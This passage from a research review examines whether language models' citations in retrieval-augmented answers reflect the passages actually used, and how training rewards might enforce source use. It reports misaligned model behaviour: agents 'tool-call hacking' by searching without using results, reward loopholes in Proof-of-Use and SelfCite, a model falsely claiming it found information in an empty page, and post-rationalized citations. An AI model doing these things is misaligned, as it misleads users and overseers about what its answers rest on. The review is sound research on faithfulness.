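Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

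A count of such cases can mislead, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control:

attributable rate = rate with the planted words − rate without them

In their main test, they planted words in a passage that the model had received but not cited. The control rate in this test is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input exactly and their settings made the model give the same output for the same input. When they instead swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2%.

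The control mattered most when they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited this passage somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, but that rate isn't evidence of post-rationalization. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected only passages that the answer already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting had an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. This doesn't mean that Wallat and colleagues' 55% is also an artefact, since they describe counting citations for the selected phrase only.

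In the main test, the attributable rate was 14.0% on NQ, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, which all use Wikipedia, and 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but pooling their counts gives 12.9%, or about one in eight.

These rates are far below Wallat and colleagues' 57%. One reason is that Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, while Wallat and colleagues counted only those in which the planted words reappeared. But the words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, so applying the same restriction would raise 14.0% to about 23% at most. Another likely reason is that Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence. Their model had to drop the original citation to add the planted one, while Command R+ could cite several documents for the same phrase.

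### Does a moved citation show that the model ignored the original passage?

The model in the Batman example may have read Ledger's name in the passage about him and then chosen a citation separately, by looking for matching words. In that case the citation would move even though the answer came from the original passage.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found some evidence of such a separate process in *How Do LLMs Cite?* They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The model was supposed to add a citation only if the document was relevant. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

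Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question between the two runs was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both. These values seem to record whether the document mentions the same country. Van Dort and Heuss found that the values at the answer itself had less influence than they expected. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with answering, but they did not trace how it produced its answers, so the two processes may overlap. In their materials, a matching name nearly always marked the relevant document, so the task required little more than matching names.

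Khan and Bhuyan suggest that a citation might also move because the altered passage contains the answer's words after the planting, and the prompt told the model to answer using only the passages. A summary about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" might even pass for partial support. They did not check by hand how often this explains a moved citation.

A moved citation is therefore good evidence that the model chose its citation by wording, so readers shouldn't treat it as a record of what the model read. It is weak evidence that the answer came from memory. A citation that doesn't move also doesn't show where the answer came from, because a model can answer from memory and then consistently cite the passage that fits best.

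### Agents trained to give right answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. Training rewarded all three for correct final answers and also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search. The table shows how often, in percent, planted words moved the citation.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
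| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent was detectably more faithful than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's rate on RAGTruth, which was 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was no longer significant when the researchers used passages from unrelated questions or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

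The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. On NQ, training would have had to halve the rate to make that much difference, and a drop from 14% to 10% could easily have gone undetected. RAGTruth had a larger sample, but its base rate was only 2.9%, so a 7-point improvement was impossible.

Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages to hold the evidence constant. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it differs from the agents' training, in which they searched several times and answered in their own format. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates come from different sets of questions. The agents might also cite differently when they choose their own passages. The experiment also had no model trained on the same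 data by imitation, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra training.

Still, the result is expected, since the rewards don't depend on which passage the agent cites. VERITAS concerns a different link, between such agents' reasoning and the text they retrieve. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their probe to training as a penalty.

### Changing the fact and watching the answer

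Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test where answers came from with large-scale counterfactual substitution. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and its passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, they conclude that it depended on the passages. If it repeats the original, they label the claim as coming from memory. They discard the 19% to 24% of cases where the answer contains neither number.

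In one case, the altered passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave the true year, 1977, and cited three of the passages. When other altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered 1967.

The first version of Abbas and colleagues' test had a flaw that roughly doubled several of their rates. They had changed the text of the passages but not the titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" now gave the year as 2029, a model could still read 2016 in the title, and the test would wrongly label its answer as coming from memory. They noticed the flaw when people who judged answers without seeing the labels disagreed with 18 of 97 labels. The flaw caused 15 of those disagreements. Among claims first labelled as coming from memory, between 31% and 95% still had the true number in a title or the question. The corrected test also changes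 titles and excludes questions that contain the number.

The table gives the percentage of claims from memory on ASQA, a set of factual questions. By default, the researchers moved dates by 18 to 40 years. A dash means they did not run that version.

| Model | Default change, titles unedited | Default change, corrected | Change of 2–5 years | Change of 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | – | 1.2 | – | – |
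| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.4 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 8.3 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 13.3 | 8.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.3 | 15.7 | – | – |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, though the differences among the three largest are uncertain. Llama did so at nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model of similar size. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

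Annual reports often repeat a figure in several places, which makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the cited passage. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI in financial research, avoids this problem by writing a new risk paragraph for each of twelve companies' reports. The researchers discard any new fact that would require a change elsewhere in the report.

### What an unchanged answer shows

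The rates depend heavily on how far the false date is from the true one. Both Qwen models that Abbas and colleagues tested this way were more likely to keep their original answer when the gap was larger. A passage that dates the first iPhone to 1967 is easy to recognize as wrong, so a model may have taken the right date from the passage in the first run and still rejected the false one in the second. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the measure as resistance to contradicting evidence, and think the smallest change comes closest to testing where an answer came from.

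In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the 14B model gave both the false number from the passages and the one from its memory, with a note that the source seemed wrong. This is more useful than choosing one number, but the other five models did it only 6 times combined. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as depending on the source. Without them, the 14B model's rate would have been 20.0%.

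Models can also follow altered figures almost perfectly. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) reports that, in a test with company filings, models gave the changed figure 99.7% of the time, and 99.5% of the time when the original also appeared as a plausible alternative, such as the figure for an earlier period. But the models received the passage with the answer and didn't have to find it in a long report, so these results are close to a best case.

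Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a related test on legal reasoning. They gave models the facts of a European human rights case and asked whether those facts violated the right to private life, then asked whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. Across six models, between 80% and 100% of outputs named the provision in the question, but changing the provision changed the verdict in only 31% to 59% of cases.

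The same facts can violate both provisions or neither, so the other verdicts may still have been based on the law. Some of the changes are also noise. When Sadhu and colleagues merely reworded the question for five of the models, 14% to 23% of the verdicts changed. Each model was tested on only 30 cases, so the individual percentages are rough.

### How the two probes differ

Planting words tests how a model chooses its citation, while changing a fact tests what its answer depends on. Four hypothetical models answering the growth question would respond as follows:

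| How the model works | Words from its answer planted on another page | Revenue changed throughout the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reads page 61 and cites it for its content | Citation stays | Answer changes |
| Reads page 61 but cites the page that shares the most words | Citation may move | Answer changes |
| Recalls the rate and cites a page for its content | Citation stays | Answer stays |
| Recalls the rate and cites the page that shares the most words | Citation may move | Answer stays |

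The two models that recall the rate post-rationalize by definition. The test that plants words fails to flag one of them and wrongly flags a model that reads the page.

Both research teams tested Qwen2.5-7B on QAMPARI. Planted words moved 9.1% of its citations, but only 2.4% of its answers stayed the same when the fact changed. These results fit a model that usually reads its passages but sometimes chooses citations by their wording. However, the 2.4% is only 3 of 124 claims, and the two tests used different prompts.

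### Why checks of support miss answers from memory

Both probes require running the model again, so a detector that scores an existing answer would use less compute. The usual tool for checking citations is an entailment checker, a model that estimates whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support from the source would reveal that a model had answered from memory.

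They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a more suspicious score to a randomly chosen answer from memory than to a randomly chosen answer from the source. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Four entailment checkers averaged 0.53 over the six models' answers. When one checker read only the passages Qwen2.5-7B had cited, it also scored 0.53, which was not statistically different from guessing.

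Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. This explanation must be right when the source is unaltered.

But that can't explain this experiment's results, because the checkers read the altered passages. None of the 35 cited answers from memory had its number in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers from the source. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker instead gave the answers from memory a higher average support score (0.33 against 0.21). It apparently didn't detect a changed number in a passage that otherwise matched the claim. A better checker could fix that, but passages in ordinary use don't contain a changed number that it could detect.

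### Comparing the model with and without its source

Abbas and colleagues got better results by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages. If a model has memorized that a film came out in 1977, it will give "1977" a high probability without any passages, and adding them will change little. If it hasn't, the passages should make a large difference. The researchers measured the change in entropy at the position of the disputed number. Entropy is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

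| Signal | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed number, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or keeping individual passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Entailment checker | 0.51 |

A whole sentence gives a weaker signal because most of its words are unrelated to the disputed fact. Removing a passage is also less informative, since another passage or the model's memory may supply the same number. A real detector wouldn't know which number to examine. When the researchers had it examine every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

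An AUROC of 0.79 is not enough to act on when answers from memory are rare. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, which is Qwen2.5-7B's rate. A detector of about this quality might catch 60% of them and wrongly flag 20% of the other 918. It would flag 49 claims correctly and 184 wrongly, so only about a fifth of its warnings would be right. If a false warning does as much harm as a missed claim, more than half of the warnings must be right for flagging to help. The highest share on any of the six models was 45%. If a missed claim does three times as much harm as a false warning, only more than a quarter must be right. Under that assumption, flagging helped noticeably with the 14B model but little or not at all with the others.

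The signal also measures what the model could answer without the passages, which is different from what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them. The AUROC on these 220 claims was only 0.65.

### Reading the model's internal state

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers on models' internal values to detect whether an answer came from memory or from a passage. In some training examples, the passage omitted a name that the model could recall without it, so the answer had to come from memory. In the rest, the passage included a name that the model couldn't recall, so the answer had to come from the passage. The classifiers reached an average F1 of up to 0.96.

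It is unclear from the training examples whether the classifiers detect that the model used a passage or only that the passage contains the answer. When the right answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, one classifier's score fell to 0.72 and another's to 0.54. When the model could have taken the answer from either memory or the passage, as with a well-known company's revenue, the classifier labelled 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage, but the test could not confirm whether those labels were right.

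Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, also compared a model's internal values with and without a document. They could often tell whether the document was likely to have been in the model's training data, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. They say this doesn't identify the source of any particular answer, since a model can read a document that it also saw in training.

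A user might ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what the model's reply depends on. As a model processes text, it stores internal values for each token and uses them later. The researchers had four models answer simple questions from a one-sentence document, edited these stored values, and then asked the models whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge.

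Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed the report, so the models weren't rereading it to decide what to report. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored values for the question and answer from one run to the other. The report switched every time to match the run the values came from, so it depends on something the model stored while answering.

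This doesn't show that the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the report they expected. For example, if the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, they expected the model to name the document as its source, though it surely could have answered without it. The stored values may record that a relevant document was available, whether or not the model used it.

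### When a right answer from memory matters

A user who opens page 61 and finds the two revenue figures has good evidence for 10.9%, however the model arrived at it. But Ding and colleagues found that few users check. For those who don't, a citation is useful only if it makes an error less likely.

A citation that the model attaches to a remembered answer doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, between 89% and 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the source. Suppose a model remembers revenue figures correctly 90% of the time and always adds a page number. A user who sees the page number should still be only 90% confident in the figure. If the model had read the page, it could have corrected some of the other 10%, so the report would have been a second source of evidence.

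Restated results can also be rare enough for a user's checks to miss them. Suppose a user asks about 100 companies, five of which have restated their results, and the model answers from memory with the originally published figures. It gets 95 right and five wrong. A user who checks 12 answers at random has about a 52% chance of finding no error. The errors are all in the reports with new information, which are the ones the user most needs the model to read.

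Depending on the source isn't enough either, because a model that always follows its source will repeat the source's mistakes, as in the answer that dated the iPhone to 1967. Reporting both numbers, as the 14B Qwen model tends to do, would help in either case. If a company had restated its revenue, the answer would give both the growth rate from the report and the one the model remembered, so the user would know to look for a restatement.

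## Can a model be rewarded for depending on its source?

Abbas and colleagues changed facts in a source to find out what finished models depended on. A developer can make the same changes during training and reward the model based on how it responds. Suppose the developer changes 2025 revenue from 457 to 489 throughout the annual report and asks for the growth rate again. The increase from 412 is now 77, or 18.7%. A model that reads page 61 gives the new rate and earns the reward, but one that answers 10.9% from memory earns nothing, even if it cites the page.

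A correctly remembered answer passes every check against the unaltered page, but altering only some of the reports can be enough to give reading a higher average reward than answering from memory. Suppose a model's memory is right about every unaltered report, earning a reward of 1 each time, while reading averages 0.9 because it is harder and sometimes fails. If the developer alters a share f of the reports, answering from memory averages 1 − f, so reading does better once f exceeds 0.1.

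The reward has to require the correct new answer, because a model that makes up a new rate each time also changes its answer when the figure changes. If the developer deletes the revenue figures instead, the model should say that the report doesn't give them, but a reward for any change would score a newly invented rate just as highly.

### Agents that search and ignore the results

*PoU* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to search agents. It describes a failure called tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns its reward by making plausible calls to search tools without really using what the tools return. Some agents settle on one tool and call it over and over. Others search, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the results.

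The proposed remedy, Proof-of-Use, starts with a fixed protocol. The agent can search the web, open a web page, search a local collection, or query a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the relations between them). Each result has an identifier. Before it continues reasoning, the agent must state whether the latest results were helpful, yes or no, and list the identifiers of the results it relies on.

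The citation reward for each step is +1 if the statement is well formed, the verdict agrees with the list, and every identifier belongs to a real result. Otherwise it is −1. The identifier check only tests whether the cited results exist, so an agent can pass it by citing any result it received.

The perturbation reward is supposed to detect use. During training, a program picks one step and alters its search results. If the agent said yes, the program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic. If the agent said no, the program replaces one result with a passage that a language model has written to look relevant. Let q be the probability the agent gives to "yes" with the real results, and q′ the probability with the altered ones:

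verdict was yes: reward = q − q′

verdict was no: reward = q′ − q

If page 61 turns into a page about gardening and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the agent earns 0.9.

A language model judge (GPT-4o-mini) scores the final answer 0, 0.5 or 1 based on whether it could be derived from the cited evidence. Ma and colleagues average this score with the answer's word overlap with the reference answer to get the answer reward. The total reward is the average of the citation, perturbation and answer rewards, or −1 if the output breaks the required format.

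### What the perturbation reward tests

The perturbation reward tests the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its final answer. Suppose an agent remembers 10.9%, finds page 61, marks it as helpful and cites it. Its verdict will change if the page is replaced with one about gardening, because that page is obviously unhelpful. The agent gets 1 for the citation, 0.9 for the perturbation and 1 for the answer, an average of 0.97. An agent that calculated the rate from the page would get the same reward. Changing 457 to 489 would distinguish the two agents, but only by their answers, since the page is equally helpful with either figure.

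A correct answer also adds little to the total reward, because overlap with the reference answer is only half of one of the three rewards, or a sixth of the total. Suppose an agent uses cost of sales instead of revenue, answers 12.3%, and the judge accepts that this could be derived from the page. Its answer has no overlap with the reference, but it still earns (1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3, or 0.8. An agent that gives the right answer without searching earns only about 0.17, because it gets no credit for citations or support.

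The reward for a "no" verdict has a different weakness. The agent earns more if it becomes more inclined to say yes after reading a passage written only to look relevant, whether or not it is true. This tests whether the verdict responds to the content of the results, but it also rewards the agent for accepting plausible text.

### Results for Proof-of-Use

Ma and colleagues first trained a 7B model to imitate search sessions written by GPT-5, then trained it with their rewards on questions from HotpotQA and 2Wiki. The table compares the result with DeepResearcher, an earlier agent trained with rewards for format and correct answers. The judge columns show how a language model judged the answers.

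| Questions | DeepResearcher, word overlap | Proof-of-Use, word overlap | DeepResearcher, judge | Proof-of-Use, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 52.8 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| 2Wiki | 59.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| NQ | 39.6 | 45.5 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 78.4 | 77.6 | 85.0 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 71.0 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 48.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 61.2 |

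The average gain is 3.0 points by word overlap and 5.2 by the judge. The rewards may not account for the whole gain, because the new agent also had a knowledge graph to search and GPT-5's sessions to imitate.

Ma and colleagues trained another DeepResearcher with the knowledge graph to see how an outcome-trained agent would handle the extra tool. It sent 94.6% of its calls to web search, 3.2% to the browser and 2.2% to the knowledge graph, compared with 51.8%, 20.7% and 27.5% for the Proof-of-Use agent. They take this as a sign that their method reduces tool-call hacking, but an agent can spread its calls evenly and still ignore every result. The Proof-of-Use agent may also have learned to spread its calls from GPT-5's sessions, which included all these tools. When the researchers added a biomedical search tool that no agent had trained with, Proof-of-Use scored 45.6 and 48.7 on two sets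 of biomedical questions, compared with 37.1 and 42.4 for the retrained DeepResearcher.

They also removed individual rewards, but they report the effects only as training curves. Without the judge's reward for supported answers, training collapsed late. Perturbing two steps per output instead of one made training steadier and improved final performance, which suggests that the perturbation reward helps.

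Ma and colleagues came closest to testing use when they replaced the text of search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues call this contrast typical but give no rates. Noticing that a page is empty is also much easier than depending on the right figures in a full one.

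### Testing the answer itself

In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) base the reward on whether the final answer depends on the retrieved evidence. At intervals during training, they copy the model, delete everything it retrieved, and have the copy answer again. If the answer changes, they count the original answer as dependent on the evidence. They also ask each question without allowing a search, to check whether the model already knows the answer.

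Repeating these tests for every training output would be slow. Cheng and colleagues therefore train two small classifiers to predict the results from the model's internal values, and retrain them as the model changes. Let d be the predicted probability that an answer depends on the evidence, and b the predicted probability that the model can answer without searching. The rewards for right answers are

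after a search: 1 + λ × d × (1 − b), minus a small cost for searching more than once

without a search: 1 + α × b

where λ and α set the size of the bonuses. Suppose both are 0.5, and compare a little-known company, whose revenue the model probably can't recall, with a famous one:

| How the model answers | Little-known company (b = 0.1) | Famous company (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Searches once and uses the evidence (d = 0.9) | 1.41 | 1.05 |
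| Searches once, then answers from memory (d = 0.1) | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Answers from memory without searching | 1.05 | 1.45 |

For the famous company, the model gets the highest reward by not searching. That makes sense for general knowledge questions, where an unnecessary search wastes time, but less sense when a user has supplied an annual report and wants the model to read it. If the company has restated its revenue, the remembered figure is wrong and b should be low. But the classifier has to predict b before the model searches, and the question may not mention the restatement.

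The deletion test also leaves the model's reasoning in place. If the model has copied 412 and 457 into its reasoning, it can still work out 10.9% after the page is deleted, so the test will count the answer as independent of the evidence. A reward based on this test could discourage the model from writing down its inputs, which a program needs to check the calculation.

Cheng and colleagues evaluated the trained models by replacing a fact in the evidence instead of deleting the evidence. They report that in their main comparisons the models followed such changes more than other search agents did, while searching less and answering about as accurately. The result is more convincing because the models had not trained on this kind of edit.

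*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards the reasoning that follows each search. The method calculates the probability of the model's next piece of reasoning and next query twice, with the latest search results visible and with them hidden. The reward is the first log-probability minus the second, averaged over the tokens. If a typical token has a probability of 0.6 with the results visible and 0.3 with them hidden, the reward is ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. If the model would have been about as likely to write the same text without the results, the reward is close to zero.

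This reward has the opposite weakness to the deletion test, because copying raises it. A sentence copied from the results is hard to predict without them, so it scores well even if it is irrelevant to the question. The reward also doesn't cover the final answer, which gets an ordinary outcome reward, so a model could discuss page 61 at length and then give the rate it remembered.

### Making the citation fit the answer

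A developer can also leave the answers alone and train the model to cite the text that they depended on. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by whether the cited sentences are necessary and sufficient for the model to make its statement:

necessity = log p(statement, full source) − log p(statement, source without the cited sentences)

sufficiency = log p(statement, cited sentences only) − log p(statement, full source)

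Here p is the probability that the model gives to its own statement when it has the text named after the comma. Adding the two cancels the terms for the full source, which leaves

reward = log p(statement, cited sentences only) − log p(statement, source without the cited sentences)

Suppose the model writes that revenue grew by 10.9% and cites the revenue row on page 61. The probabilities below are invented, and only their ratio matters.

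| Situation | Probability with only the cited row | Probability without the cited row | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only page 61 has the figures | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| The chairman's letter also gives the rate | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| The model remembers the rate | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The chairman's letter makes the revenue row unnecessary, so a good citation gets a slightly negative score. When the model remembers the rate, removing any passage makes little difference, so every citation scores about zero and the reward gives almost no guidance about which passage to cite. The reward also can't discourage the model from using its memory, because only the citations vary, not the statement.

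Chuang and colleagues started with an 8B model that could already cite individual sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and chose the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these choices to its original citations, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements. The resulting score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone, and 79.1 with both. The training required no human labels and barely changed answer accuracy (69.6 before and 69.8 after). But the score measures support, so it doesn't show how closely the new citations match what the answers depended on.

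The reward favours long citations, because a longer passage is more likely to affect the response when removed and to be enough to support it when kept alone. When Chuang and colleagues trained on the chosen citations without correcting for this, the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. They then added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations, so that the model couldn't identify the better citation by its length. Precision rose to 82.3%, with an average length of 106 tokens. When they trained on 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000, citations grew again, to 195 tokens, and precision fell to 75.3%.

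### Training on altered documents

If a developer alters the documents before training begins, an ordinary reward for right answers is enough to reward a model for using them. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 examples for this purpose, based on two existing sets of questions about passages, SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program finds the name, date or number that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, which becomes the right answer. In one altered passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of to Saint Bernadette, so a model has to answer "Kiyomori".

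Ju and colleagues report that all 200 randomly chosen examples passed an automatic check, which tested mainly whether the new name was present and the old one gone. The check covered only SQuAD, and one of the two TriviaQA examples they print looks faulty. The question is which islands use the rufiyaa as their currency, and the recorded answer is Sri Lanka, but the printed excerpt from the altered passage still has the Maldives. If the rest of the passage does too, a model that reads it correctly would get no reward. Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the data. According to their acknowledgements, an AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision.

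Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, trained models partly on altered passages. Their method, CANOE, uses 10,000 questions that GPT-4o wrote from a database of facts, together with passages that contain the answers. Some passages state a fact plainly, some require several steps of reasoning, and some mix in unrelated material. In a fourth group, GPT-4o wrote each passage around a false fact.

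The model writes a long answer and then a short one. The short answer earns 1 if it matches the recorded answer exactly. To score the long answer, a program gives it to the model in place of the passage and checks whether the model can still find the right short answer. Si and colleagues added this second reward because models trained only on short answers learned to copy phrases and lost the ability to write long answers. This second reward doesn't catch invented specifics. If a long answer gives the correct growth rate and adds a made-up figure for Brazil, the model can still find the growth rate in it, so the long answer earns the full reward.

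Si and colleagues report that CANOE raised the overall score of an 8B Llama model by 22.6% across 11 tasks. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which presents a competing method, compares methods on ConFiQA, a set of questions about passages with altered facts. Its figures are percentages of answers that exactly match the altered passage. Context-DPO is an earlier method that trains a model to prefer answers that follow the passage, and KRE changes only the prompt.

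| Model and method | One step, altered fact | Several steps, one altered fact | Several steps, several altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 41.3 | 22.5 |
| with KRE | 74.7 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| with Context-DPO | 76.7 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| with CANOE | 77.7 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 55.1 | 50.2 |
| with KRE | 67.3 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| with Context-DPO | 63.9 | 55.0 | 50.1 |
| with CANOE | 86.5 | 80.7 | 81.7 |

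CANOE made both models follow altered passages much more often, while Context-DPO helped Llama but not Qwen. On the simplest questions, changing the prompt gave Llama most of the benefit of training. But on FaithEval, another test of following a passage, the same prompting method lowered Llama's exact matches from 53.1% to 12.1%, while CANOE raised them to 56.3%.

### Cost, and edits that a model can spot

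Tests that run during training take extra computing time. Ma and colleagues perturbed only one step per output because each additional step multiplied the computation. Chuang and colleagues' reward and the one for reasoning after a search take less computation than generating a new answer, since the model only rescores text it has already written. Cheng and colleagues' classifiers replace most of their tests with predictions. Altered documents add no computing time during training once someone has prepared them.

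But a model may learn to recognize altered documents. It could then follow the source when a passage looks odd and otherwise rely on memory, which would earn full reward in training but still miss a restated figure. Simple replacement leaves many clues. One of Ju and colleagues' altered passages says that the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". Their program also doesn't adjust pronouns, so it can change a person's name and leave the wrong "he" or "she".

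Financial reports are especially hard to alter convincingly because their figures depend on each other. With cost of sales at $301 million, revenue of $457 million leaves a gross profit of $156 million. If the developer changes revenue to $489 million, gross profit has to change to $188 million, along with every margin and total that depends on it. The size of the change also matters. In Abbas and colleagues' study, models kept their original answer more often when the false date was far from the true one.

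Si and colleagues had a language model write a new passage around the false fact, which avoids some of these clues. Rewriting a whole annual report consistently would be much harder. A developer could instead look for real documents that contradict the model's memory, such as restated accounts. These contain no tampering to detect, but there are far fewer of them.

### Learning to obey false documents

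A high score on ConFiQA means that a model repeats false statements when a passage contains them. Developers want this when a user asks what a report says, but it may leave the user worse off if the report is forged or mistaken. Without special training, larger models follow altered passages less often. In Si and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B matched the altered passages 38.1% of the time and Llama-3-8B 49.2%. Si and colleagues treat departing from the passage as a lack of faithfulness, although it is sometimes the better response.

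Training can also make a model worse at ordinary questions. One of Si and colleagues' comparison models, an 8B Llama trained by imitation, improved from 49.2% to 65.1% on altered passages. But its exact matches fell from 31.1% to 19.2% on FollowRAG, whose questions and search results are closer to ordinary use.

Exact matching also discourages a model from reporting both its source's figure and the one it remembers. If the reward requires "18.7%", an answer that also warns about the remembered $457 million gets no reward unless the model puts the warning outside its short answer.

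*EchoSpec* (2026) reports how often search agents defer to claims that other documents merely repeat. As these repetitions, or echoes, rose from one to eight, the share of searches that reached the primary evidence fell from 53–72% to 20–31%, depending on the agent. The echoes filled the top search results, and the agents stopped looking. Agents weighed the primary evidence well when they found it, but with eight echoes, those that never saw it deferred to the repeated claim in 70–85% of cases.

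Rewarding a model for depending on retrieved text would not stop it from following eight blog posts that repeat a wrong figure, because that is still depending on its source. *EchoSpec* instead describes training material in which some changes should alter the answer and others should not. In the annual report example, changing the revenue row to 489 should change the answer to 18.7%, and a model that relies on memory will fail this test. Adding eight blog posts that give revenue as 489, while the report still has 457, should leave the answer at 10.9%, and a model that goes along with whatever it reads most often will get this wrong.

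Another test is to delete the evidence and see whether the model abstains. Rewards for right answers seem to make models worse at this, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing would predict. *EchoSpec* reports that Qwen2.5-7B initially abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Training with the Search-R1 method, which rewarded right answers and used only separate, answerable questions, lowered that rate to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps in three runs. A developer who trains only on reports with altered figures, and none with missing figures, may therefore get a model that follows the change to 489 but still invents revenue for Brazil.
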